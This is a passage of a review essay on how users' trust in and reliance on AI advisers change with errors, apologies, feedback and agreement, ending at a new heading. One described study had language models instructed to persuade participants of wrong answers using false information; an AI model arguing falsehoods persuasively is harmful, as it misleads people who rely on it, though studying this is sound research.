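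Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that late errors damaged trust more than early ones. Their 364 participants looked at 14 images that an AI had classified, playing either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. In most groups, the AI made one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake came first, last or at a random point, and earlier raters had judged it severe or mild. In the remaining groups, the AI made no mistakes.

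Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image. Average trust was slightly higher when the mistake came first (3.11) than when it came last (3.01). Severity mattered much more when the mistake came last, with trust averaging 2.72 after a severe mistake and 3.35 after a mild one. One participant said the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Significant differences between individual groups appeared only in the military setting. Freel and colleagues list significant differences between a severe final mistake and either mild mistakes or none, but not between a severe final mistake and an equally severe first one. Their evidence that late errors are worse than early ones is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests.

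Differences in when researchers measure trust can explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a learner driver updates her belief in an assistant by the Beta-Bernoulli formula, starting at 0.70 with a belief strength S of 10. She sees 14 answers, 13 of them right.

| Position of the wrong answer | Belief just before it | Belief just after it | Belief after all 14 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
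| last | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The early error lowers her belief by six percentage points and the late one by four, because by then she has more evidence. A researcher who measures the drop will conclude that early errors are worse, as Kahr and colleagues did, but one who measures her belief only at the end will find no difference. In this model, a long record of good answers should by itself make her more tolerant of late errors.

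A late error can leave lower trust at the end only if some of the reaction to an error fades with time, as the irritation of Kim and colleagues' pharmacists may have done. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the mistake last gave their rating immediately afterwards, while those who saw it first saw 13 correct classifications before giving theirs. The researchers point out that a late mistake leaves less opportunity for repair. If they had shown everyone another 13 correctly classified images and asked again, the gap might have disappeared.

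Experiments with robots fit this pattern. Freel and colleagues cite one in which failures at the end of a task reduced trust most when participants rated their trust after the experiment. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite Desai and colleagues, who measured trust in real time and found that early unreliability had the greater effect. But Freel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which severe errors at the start did more harm, so the timing of the measurement cannot be the only factor.

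It also doesn't explain why the effect of an early error on reliance persisted in *When Algorithms Err* but not in Kahr and colleagues' experiment. The two studies might differ because of the size of the error or how much control users had over the advice. The participants with the legal cases had a good deal of control, since they gave their own assessment first and then decided how far to revise it.

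### Apologies, explanations and updates

Developers can also try to repair trust with a message. Pareek and colleagues compared four kinds of message after the phase in which their AI was right only 20% of the time. By then, trust had fallen from 3.94 to 3.20 among participants who judged shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 among those who judged animals. Participants received no feedback, but they could recognise many of the errors themselves because half of the pictures showed familiar things such as circles and cats. When the AI had just named a familiar picture correctly, their odds of accepting its name for the next unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high.

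Before the last phase, four groups of participants each read a different message: an apology from the AI, a denial that it was to blame, a promise to do better, or a notice that developers had updated the model. A fifth group read nothing. The AI then returned to 80% accuracy for everyone. Trust recovered only partly in the group without a message, and one participant wrote that "the AI has to re-earn my trust".

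The update notice worked best. Participants who read it ended with trust about 0.7 points higher than those who read no message, and they trusted the AI more than they had after the first phase. Apologies came second, significantly beating denials by a little over half a point. Promises did about as well as no message, and denials did worst. Only the update notice was statistically significantly better than no message. The ranking was the same in the shapes and animals tasks, which makes it more credible, although only 30 participants read each message in each task.

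The Beta-Bernoulli formula can account for both the partial recovery and the success of the update notice. Suppose a user starts at 0.70 with an S of 10 and can check every answer. Her belief is 0.75 after the first phase, 0.57 after the second and 0.63 after the third. It stays below 0.75 because the eight failures of the second phase still count. But if she believes that developers have replaced the model, those failures are only weak evidence about the new one. If she starts again from 0.70, she finishes the last phase at 0.75. An apology gives her no reason to disregard old errors, so any effect it has must come from something other than the evidence.

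In this experiment, the AI actually improved after the notice. A notice that raised trust when the AI had not improved would cause over-reliance, but Pareek and colleagues did not test that case.

Other measures have not clearly helped. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025), 68 people saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Each participant received confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do, or some control over it and a way to give feedback. After every answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model. Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and more slowly later. The curve was equivalent for all three measures, but every participant received one of them,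 so they may all have helped equally or not at all.

Trust recovered far more slowly than rated reliability, but the two ratings concern different things. A correct fourth answer deserves a high reliability rating even if the third was wrong, while trust in the model should still reflect the earlier error. Under the Beta-Bernoulli formula, a user with a belief of 0.75 needs three right answers to return to that level after one wrong answer.

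Slow recovery alone is therefore not evidence of lasting damage. Participants did express lasting distrust in their comments, despite the model's later accuracy, and Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may harm trust permanently. But everyone saw the error on the same question, so the experiment can't show whether trust would have recovered more easily after a later error.

Han and Ko's second experiment, with 294 participants, does include people who saw no error. For some participants, the adviser's recommendation in the second round led to a loss. Half of them then read an explanation of what had gone wrong, the system's limits and how to interpret later advice. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

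| Second round | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate advice | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| error, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

Trust finished above its starting level in all three groups, although the rise after an error without an explanation narrowly missed statistical significance. Trust rose even among people who saw no error, perhaps because they had become familiar with the task, so a return to the starting level is too lenient a test of recovery. Compared more fairly, with the people who saw no error, the error without an explanation still left trust about a tenth of a point lower. Pareek and colleagues had no group with constant accuracy, so some of the gain after their update notice may also have come from familiarity.

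Han and Ko report that people who read an explanation regained significantly more trust between the second and third rounds. But the average ratings of the two groups that saw the error were within 0.05 points of each other in the first round and within 0.02 in the third, so they must have differed mainly in the second. Since participants gave their second-round ratings before reading the explanation, it probably didn't cause that difference. The third-round averages suggest that the explanation had little effect on final trust.

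People with more financial knowledge reacted more strongly to the error, and their trust recovered more afterwards. This may be because they were better at judging what to infer about an adviser from a single loss, but they too were making hypothetical decisions in a session of 15 to 20 minutes.

### Recovery of trust and recovery of reliance

Most of the evidence on trust repair is self-reported. Han and Ko measured reliance with a questionnaire about whether participants intended to keep using the adviser. Pareek and colleagues recorded on every trial whether participants agreed with the AI, but they compared the messages using trust ratings. There is little evidence here that an apology or an explanation changes how often people follow the next piece of advice.

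In Kahr and colleagues' experiment, late errors lowered trust without significantly lowering reliance. This could happen if the learner follows the assistant whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is. If she puts her own chances at 65%, a late error that lowers her estimate of the assistant's chances from 87% to 83% doesn't stop her from following it. An early error that lowers her estimate from 70% to 64% does. After three more right answers, her estimate is back up to 71%, and she is following the assistant again.

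In an older experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, cited by Freel and colleagues, participants continued to rely on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, by contrast, describes a betting game in which trust was easily damaged. The AI stated how confident it was in each answer, and a few wrong answers with inaccurate confidence estimates were enough to reduce users' trust and performance. Recovery was very slow. An error made with high confidence casts doubt on the system's later statements of confidence as well as its answers, which may be why trust takes longer to recover from it than from an isolated mistake.

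A 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, also concludes that trust and reliance change differently over time. It found that people became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, and it cautions that the resulting recovery of trust may not always be appropriate. Tolerance helps when the errors are incidental but does harm when the system has become worse.

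Recovery also depends on whether people keep seeing the system's advice. In the experiments with legal cases, pictures and trivia questions, participants were shown the AI's answers automatically, so they could hardly miss an improvement. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' experiment, participants had to ask for the system's suggestions. Among those who had only bad sessions, the share who asked at the start of a session fell from 54% in the first to 33% in the third. In the group whose system improved after two bad sessions, nine of the 24 participants did not ask on the first search of the third session, so they did not see that the system's suggestion was now right. In everyday use, where people can stop consulting a system, trust may recover less often than in experiments that keep showing them its answers.

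## Can users learn how reliable a system is if nobody tells them the right answer?

The learner driver can check her practice questions against an answer key. If she asks the same assistant whether a noise from the brakes is dangerous, or which insurance will be cheapest over ten years, she may not find out for a long time, or ever, whether its answer was right. She still gains experience with the assistant, but she can learn about its accuracy only from clues she notices herself.

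*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on what people learn about an adviser when they are told the right answers and when they are not.

### Five conversations with the same adviser

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and students got about half of them right. One concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and the day on which it reaches half its day-ten size. (The answer is day nine, not day five.)

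Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and instructed it to be as persuasive as possible, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, students answered the question again and then saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's first answer, so the share of students it persuaded is a switch rate. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers.

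| Adviser's record over four conversations | Switched in the fifth, with feedback | Switched in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| always right | 95% | 90% |
| right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. Four wrong answers in a row left the model as persuasive as four right ones.

With feedback, students relied less on an adviser that had always been wrong, but 61% of those who disagreed with it still switched to its answer on the fifth question. Some would have changed their answer anyway, because students were very unsure about that question, with an average confidence of only 21%. The researchers assumed that a student with no confidence would switch half of the time by chance and a certain one never, which gives a baseline of about 40%. The 61% was significantly higher than that. On the fourth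 question, which students had answered confidently, only 35% of those who disagreed with the adviser switched. The adviser's bad track record therefore protected students mainly when they were already confident in their own answer.

Students judged the always-wrong adviser more harshly than their behaviour suggested. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right adviser. They thought it almost equally likely that the always-wrong adviser had made mistakes or that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The difference matters for later advice because an honest mistake about physics reveals little about an adviser's answers on other subjects, while an adviser set up to mislead is a poor guide to all of them.

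### Confident answers and one-line hints

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed in ways other than feedback. The third experiment removed this problem by assigning 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. It also made the last question much harder for the adviser, which always argued for the wrong answer to students who had all answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Half of the students had conversations with the adviser as before, while the others saw only a one-line hint that gave the adviser's answer without reasons.

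| Format | Feedback | Switched after an always-right record | Switched after an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|
| conversation | yes | 67% | 21% |
| conversation | no | 38% | 48% |
| hint | yes | 25% | 6% |
| hint | no | 19% | 16% |

The result of the first two experiments held up. Without feedback, neither difference was statistically significant, not even the odd one in which the always-wrong adviser did better.

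Conversation made the adviser more persuasive in every group, but it didn't clearly help students learn from the adviser's record. After feedback, an always-right record multiplied the odds of switching by about eight in conversations and about five for hints, and Jones and colleagues detected no difference between these effects. They therefore suggest that students learned how good an indicator the adviser's answer was, and did not need to build a relationship through talk. The record did have a larger effect in conversation on a secondary measure, how far students' confidence moved, but this difference was only just significant.

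The 67% is also an example of over-reliance caused by a good record. These students had seen the adviser get all four of its earlier answers right. The first time the adviser was wrong, two thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

### Is reliance high from the start?

Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on language models starts high and falls when users see errors, rather than building gradually as they see successes. In the second experiment, switch rates were high in the first conversation and showed no systematic change afterwards. The fourth experiment tested the idea more directly, with 263 American adults recruited online. Everyone received feedback, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant given the same instructions to persuade. The adviser was either always right or right half of the time. The researchers chose all five questions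 from the same confidence range, about 90%, so that the first and last conversations would be comparable.

When GPT-5 disagreed with participants in the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of them. After giving four right answers, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. When half of its earlier answers had been right, it persuaded 55%.

However, a rate that starts at 83% has little room to rise. The comparison is also flawed, as the researchers point out, because most of the first conversations concerned true claims, which are easier to defend, while half of the last ones concerned false claims. When they used only first conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to defend a true or a false claim, the rate rose from 74% to 90%. That increase was significant, but only marginally so in a further check.

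In the third experiment, about 44% of students who got no feedback gave up their confident answer in conversation, whatever the adviser's record. With feedback, 67% did so after the adviser had always been right and 21% after it had always been wrong, so confirmed successes raised reliance by about as much as confirmed failures lowered it. This is another reason to doubt that reliance is always high from the start. That description fits well when people are unsure of the answer and the adviser is fluent, but where students had firm opinions, the adviser did earn reliance, provided someone confirmed that it had been right.

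Feedback may have raised reliance partly by showing students that their own confidence was unreliable. The researchers had chosen two of the four questions before the last because the student had answered them confidently but wrongly. Students who saw the correct answers learned of these mistakes, and those with the always-right adviser also learned that it had been right on both questions.

A good record barely helped human advisers. They persuaded 51% of participants after being right every time and 45% after being right half the time. Herold and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, with people giving past success more weight when they believed the source was human. But participants in that study saw only lists of outcomes, while participants here also heard the adviser's reasons, and the human advisers often gave bad ones. When defending a true claim, they made false statements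 in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Participants estimated that always-right humans and always-right models had been wrong about equally often, but a good record raised reliability ratings only for the models.

Several features of these experiments limit how far the results apply to ordinary use. The finding about missing feedback comes only from students at one American university, because the fourth experiment gave everyone feedback. Conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average, and participants had all five in one session and earned nothing extra for correct answers. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5. People also don't normally tell an assistant to defend a falsehood as persuasively as it can, and a model that makes an accidental mistake might argue for it less skilfully or leave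 more signs that something is wrong.

### Noticing a wrong answer without distrusting its source

Even without feedback, students had some sense of when the adviser was wrong. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-right adviser persuaded 83% of the students who disagreed with it, while the always-wrong adviser persuaded only 53%. Part of this gap appeared in the first conversation, before the adviser had any track record. Across the first conversations of all four experiments, the models persuaded 82% of people when they argued for a true claim and 60% when they argued for a false one.

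This advantage of true claims depended on what people already believed. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about one percentage point for someone 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for someone 90% confident. Almost all of it came from people who were confident in a correct answer and refused to change it. There was no advantage with one-line hints, so people seem to have needed both an argument to examine and some knowledge to judge it by. The advantage was also unstable. In the third experiment, it was barely visible in first conversations without feedback (65% against 59%). Some of it arose because the AI models abandoned their assigned position in 8% of the conversations where it was false and almost never where it was true.

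Students did not carry their doubts forward. Those who had resisted false claims in the first four conversations were just as easy to persuade in the fifth, although in the exit survey they did say that the always-wrong adviser had made more errors than the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Alternatively, their doubts may have lowered their trust slightly, but they had almost no opinion on the fifth question and so were too easily persuaded for the effect to show. The third experiment counts against this explanation, because it found no such effect either, even though its last question was one students were sure about.

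Clinicians can also be suspicious of wrong advice and follow it anyway. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, answered three questions about their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

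On average, clinicians trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than correct ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The fifth patient is the most informative, because the first four recommendations had all been correct and clinicians had no reason to expect an error. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 for the fourth recommendation to 3.6 for the fifth, which was wrong. The clinicians must have found something implausible in the recommendation or in the case. Even so, 28 of the 68 accepted it, and across the whole study they accepted half of all wrong recommendations.

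From the second patient on, participants in this study knew how the AI had done on every earlier case, so the study did not test learning without feedback. Each extra point of trust in one recommendation went with about a quarter of a point more trust in the next. This looks like carry-over, but Choudhury and colleagues warn that people who rate generously tend to do so every time. The order of the cases was also fixed, so some of the wrong recommendations may have received low ratings because the cases were difficult. The study does show that clinicians do not always reject recommendations they have little trust in.

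### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Older experiments found that people can learn how good an adviser is without seeing the correct answers. Jones and colleagues describe one by Yaniv and Kleinberger from 2000, in which participants guessed the years of historical events and received an adviser's estimate with a range around it. Both the range and the estimate gave participants clues about the adviser's knowledge. An adviser who dates an event to between 1100 and 2020 clearly does not know when it happened. An adviser who dates the signing of the United States constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it, while an estimate of 1778 may fit what the participant half remembers. Participants have much less to judge by when an adviser only chooses between two answers.

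Even with two-choice questions, one clue is always available, which is whether the adviser agrees with the user. If the user is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b)

The table shows how often users of different ability would agree with a weaker and a stronger assistant.

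| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an assistant that is right 60% of the time | Agreement with an assistant that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 71% | 54% | 63% |
| 90% | 58% | 74% |

A user who is guessing agrees with every assistant half of the time, so she learns nothing about their accuracy. A user who is right 71% of the time can in principle tell the two assistants apart, but a 20-point difference in their accuracy becomes a difference of only about eight points in how often they agree with her. She would need roughly seven times as many answers as someone with an answer key to distinguish them equally well. If she takes agreement as a direct measure of accuracy, she will also underrate good assistants, because even one that is always right would agree with her only 71% of the time.

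Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people improve on counting agreements by weighing each agreement or disagreement by their own confidence. Suppose a user is 95% sure of her answer and the adviser disagrees. From her point of view, the adviser has only a 5% chance of being right, so she should trust it much less. If she was 55% sure, the adviser has a 45% chance of being right, and she learns very little from the disagreement. Confident answers are usually more accurate, so agreement on them is a better guide to the adviser's reliability. This method also lets a user discover that an adviser is better than she is, which counting agreements alone does not.

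In their first experiment, researchers asked 46 volunteers to judge which of two boxes, shown for about a sixth of a second, contained more dots. They adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Each volunteer received advice about 100 times from each of four virtual advisers, presented as people with faces and recorded voices. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Within each pair, one adviser's expressions of certainty matched its accuracy and the other's did not. Only half of the volunteers learned whether their final answers were correct.

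Volunteers without feedback relied more on advisers who were more accurate, and on advisers whose certainty was a better guide to their accuracy. They did not differ significantly from volunteers with feedback, but with 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The group without feedback also tended to rate these advisers as more trustworthy, though the effect of accuracy on that group's ratings alone fell just short of significance.

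Agreement misleads people when they and the adviser make the same mistakes. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with volunteers on about 80% of questions, because it shared most of their errors. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed on only 60%, because it was often right where they were wrong. Without feedback, volunteers' trust ratings followed agreement, not accuracy. Accurate advisers did influence their decisions somewhat more than inaccurate ones, but agreement had a larger effect. Even volunteers with feedback placed some extra trust in advisers who agreed with them.

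These results help to explain why the students in the conversation experiments learned so little. Jones and colleagues arranged for the adviser to agree with each student on exactly two of the first four questions, however accurate the adviser was. The always-right adviser agreed on the two questions the student had answered correctly, and the always-wrong adviser agreed on the two the student had answered wrongly. The student had been about 90% sure of each of the four answers. Under the method Pescetelli and Yeung propose, the student should credit the adviser with 0.9 of a right answer for each agreement and 0.1 for each disagreement, which comes to two out of four in every group. The Beta-Bernoulli formula then gives every student the same belief about the adviser, so students could have identified the bad adviser only by the quality of its arguments.

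Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have blocked this kind of learning. Outside such an experiment, people's confident answers are usually right, so a bad assistant would contradict them more often than a good one. In these experiments, however, students were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. The results therefore show that people fail to learn without feedback when agreement carries no information about the assistant's accuracy, but people might still learn when it does.

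In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) in effect ran the reverse test, fixing the system's accuracy and varying how often it agreed with participants. The 301 online participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. In the first 20 cases, which earlier participants had answered confidently, the model was right 70% of the time for every group, but it agreed with participants' first answers on about 45%, 67% or 90% of the cases, depending on the group. All groups then received identical predictions on ten difficult cases, still without feedback.

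Participants who had experienced the most agreement with the model switched to its prediction more often than those who had experienced the least, by about half a standard deviation. They did so whether the prediction was right or wrong. They also considered the model more accurate, more competent and easier to understand, although it had been no more accurate than the others. Reliance therefore changed with agreement even though accuracy stayed the same. In the conversation experiments, where accuracy varied but agreement did not, reliance did not change. Without feedback, people seem to judge whether a system is right by whether it agrees with them.

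A third experiment complicates this rule. Lu and Yin kept the level of agreement roughly constant and varied how sure participants were about the cases. Disagreeing with the model on cases they were sure about lowered participants' later reliance on it only if they had also been sure about the cases where they agreed. If they had agreed mainly on cases they were unsure about, how sure they were when they disagreed made no difference. A simple formula that raises or lowers the model's rating after each answer would not predict this. One possible reason is that people also revise their opinion of themselves. After agreeing mostly on cases they were unsure about, participants tended to rate both the model and their own judgement lower.

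In another experiment, with 466 participants, Lu and Yin showed people the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before the last ten. Participants were not told which predictions had been wrong. Their later reliance depended on the accuracy figure, and how often they had agreed with the model no longer had a significant effect of its own. If anything, among those who saw the 80% figure, people who had often disagreed with the model relied on it slightly more, perhaps because they concluded that they had been wrong themselves.

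### When the system gets better or worse

A system's reliability can change while people are using it, making what they have learned about it out of date. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, lowered the quality of advice partway through a session to see whether people would notice. The 131 participants, at Paderborn University and online, either sorted abstract shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They did the task alone first, then with simulated AI advice on a later day. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three, and 90% again for the last three. The published procedure mentions feedback only for practice trials.

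The paper contradicts itself about how trust changed after the advice became worse. According to its abstract, trust rose and distrust fell. The results, discussion and conclusion report the reverse, with trust falling and not recovering when the advice improved. The regression table does not settle the matter. With the weights listed in the paper, its coefficients point to a rise, but the accompanying text describes them as a fall. The study is therefore poor evidence that trust either rose or fell.

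Performance is easier to interpret. On a scale where zero means guessing, participants scored about 0.95 on their own and 2.0 with the good advice. Their score fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 during the bad phase and returned to 2.0 when the advice improved. If the bad phase had put them off the system, they should have benefited less from the good advice that followed. They did not follow the advice blindly. When it differed from the answer they had given alone, their final answer agreed with it 74% of the time when it was right and 35% when it was wrong. Because they gave the two answers at least a day apart, they would have changed some of them without any advice.

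Peters and Scharlau also told about half of the participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The instruction made little difference and, if anything, did slight harm. Participants told to be sceptical improved by 0.85 with advice, compared with 0.89 for the others, and they benefited a little less from right advice while losing about as much from wrong advice. Only one of the four versions of the experiment, with the shapes in the laboratory, suggested a benefit. A general warning does not help users work out which answers to doubt. The students in the conversation experiments had also read that their adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

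Even with feedback, people may not notice that a system's reliability has changed. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) describes an experiment in which 80 online participants judged 300 images, each with 51% of its pixels in one colour and 49% in another. For each image, an automated assistant gave a recommendation, and participants then saw the true answer. The assistant's reliability changed by ten percentage points every 50 images, rising from 50% to 100% for one group and falling from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

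The group that began with the reliable assistant trusted it more throughout, and trust did not change significantly in either group. Slow updating alone does not explain this. The assistant's cumulative reliability fell from 100% to 75% in one group and rose from 50% to 75% in the other, so users who averaged its whole track record should have ended with similar trust in both groups.

Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, most strongly in the group that had started with reliable advice. This suggests that the group kept following the advice as it got worse. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as complacency, but following the advice may have been partly sensible, because the images were so hard to judge that an assistant with 60% accuracy could still have been more accurate than participants judging alone. The short report gives no direct measure of how often participants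 followed the advice, but its results are evidence against the idea that feedback on every answer is enough to keep trust in line with reliability.

Participants in Pareek and colleagues' study lost trust even without feedback, after the system's accuracy fell by 60 percentage points and it made many obvious errors. Holland and Neyedli gave their participants complete feedback, but accuracy fell only from 90% to 80%, which meant about five more errors in 50 images.

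### Conditions for learning

Quick feedback is the most dependable way for users to learn how reliable a system is, at least when its reliability is stable, but a few rounds of it reveal only large differences. In the first conversation experiment, after four rounds of feedback, switch rates clearly differed between the always-right and always-wrong advisers, but the rate for the half-right adviser did not differ significantly from either. Users who see the outcome only when they follow the advice get even less information.

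Users can learn how reliable a system is without feedback if their own answers are right well above chance, they make different mistakes from the system, and they compare enough answers. An experienced driver who asks an assistant about road rules meets these conditions fairly well, but beginners, who have the most reason to ask, do not. Someone who shares a common misconception with the assistant doesn't meet them either, and each time the two agree because of it, both will seem more reliable than they are.

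A published accuracy figure can make up for some of the missing feedback, as it did in Lu and Yin's experiment, provided it is up to date and comes from questions like the user's own. A few questions with known answers can also help. A user who is right 71% of the time learns about as much about the system's reliability from ten of these as from 70 questions where she can compare the system's answers only with her own.

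## Does following advice once make people more likely to follow it again?

A learner driver who followed her AI assistant's advice on most questions yesterday will probably follow it on most questions today. She may have learned that the assistant is usually right. She may be someone who follows advice readily, in which case yesterday's session changed nothing. Or following the advice may have changed her behavior, for instance because it spared her the effort of thinking each question through. Prior reliance causes later reliance only in the last case. Several experiments show that reliance persists, but few can distinguish between these explanations.

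### Trust and reliance from one round to the next

*Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), by the group that studied early and late errors with 14 legal cases, examines how earlier rounds affect later ones. Participants estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Each participant received advice of either high or low accuracy, with explanations that were either human-like or abstract.

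Kahr and colleagues found that participants trusted the accurate AI more than the less accurate one and relied on it more. Reliance did not decline over the 20 cases, and trust in the accurate AI rose. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the advice was accurate. People's trust in earlier rounds predicted their trust in later ones, whether the researchers used ratings from prior rounds or each person's cumulative trust across them. Earlier trust also predicted later reliance, and Kahr and colleagues say that trust and reliance influence each other. They got similar results when they repeated the experiment.

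An earlier conference paper, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), describes the same design with 20 cases and the same main results. The dissertation *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* lists two studies of accuracy and explanations in this task. The 2023 paper therefore probably reports the original experiment, and the 2024 paper adds the replication and the analysis of earlier rounds, making two experiments in total, not three.

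The researchers controlled how accurate the advice was, so the difference in how participants responded to the accurate and inaccurate AI is good evidence that a track record affects trust and reliance. But participants chose how far to follow the advice in each round. The links between rounds are therefore correlations that could arise even if nobody's reliance in one round affected their reliance in the next.

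*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) includes a preliminary study, done for work on assistants that adapt to a user's trust, of how trust in an AI related to reliance on it in the next problem. Sixty laypeople answered school science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed fictional patients, each working through 30 problems. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time for everyone except half of the laypeople, who had an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time.

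The researchers grouped the problems by the participant's last trust rating and calculated a switch rate for each group. Groups with higher ratings had higher switch rates, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three settings. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

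Those correlations make the relationship look stronger than it is, because they compare group averages. Suppose switching rises steadily from 30% of cases at a trust of 0 to 70% at a trust of 10, with equally many cases at each level. The averages then correlate perfectly with trust, but single ratings correlate with single decisions at only about 0.25. Srinivasan and Thomason also acknowledge that users whose trust is generally low contribute more of the low-trust cases, so some of the difference between low and high trust is a difference between people. The frequent ratings don't seem to be a problem, since a separate check found that reporting trust did not affect reliance.

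The same researchers also tried to work out a user's trust from the events of the session alone. One of their rules carries over part of the old trust after each answer:

new trust = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old trust

The outcome is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how fast old experience fades. In 30 sessions the researchers set aside for testing, this rule's estimates correlated at 0.43 with the trust people reported, compared with 0.35 for the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. The best method, a regression model, reached 0.51, which explains only about a quarter of the variation in trust. None of the methods took the user's usual level of trust into account, so lasting differences between people may explain much of the rest.

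### Persistence without carry-over

Lasting differences between people can produce the appearance of carry-over where there is none. Imagine a group in which half of the users always follow 80% of advice and the other half 20%, and nobody's choice affects their next one. Of the people who have just followed a piece of advice, 80% are frequent followers. The chance that one of them follows the next piece is

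0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Of the people who have just ignored advice, only 20% are frequent followers, and the same calculation gives

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

In data pooled across all these users, people would be more than twice as likely to follow a piece of advice if they had followed the previous one than if they had not. Yet making one of these users follow advice one more time would not change whether she follows the next piece.

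The finding about cumulative trust in the jail-time experiment has the same weakness. If each rating is the sum of a person's fixed level of trust and random noise, and the two have equal variance, any two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.50. The average of nine earlier ratings correlates with the tenth at 0.67, because averaging reduces the noise and so gives a better estimate of the person's fixed level. In this example, a long history predicts trust better than the last rating does, even though no round affects any other.

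Comparing rounds further apart gives more information. The table compares people who followed advice a given number of rounds earlier with people who ignored it. It shows the difference, in percentage points, in how often the two groups follow advice now, under three assumptions. The first column of results describes the group above. In the second, users also follow either 80% or 20% of advice, but each has a 10% chance of changing type after every round, as might happen if their trust drifted. In the third, everyone is alike, but following a piece of advice directly changes the chance of following the next one to 68%, and ignoring it changes that chance to 32%.

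| Rounds apart | Fixed differences between people | Drifting trust | Direct effect of the last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 29 | 36 |
| 2 | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| 5 | 36 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

Fixed differences between people and a direct effect of having followed advice both make a person's choices similar from one round to the next, but only fixed differences still make them similar ten rounds apart. All three explanations probably apply to real users, so researchers need long series of choices to tell them apart and can't rely on relating each round only to the previous one.

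Questionnaires are a poor way to control for differences between people. Biswas and colleagues found that participants whose stated beliefs about an AI stayed flat throughout one task were more likely to show the same pattern on another, so the pattern depended partly on the person, though many showed it on only one task. But no trait the researchers measured, including AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking and propensity to trust automation, predicted who would show it.

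### Comparing people with themselves

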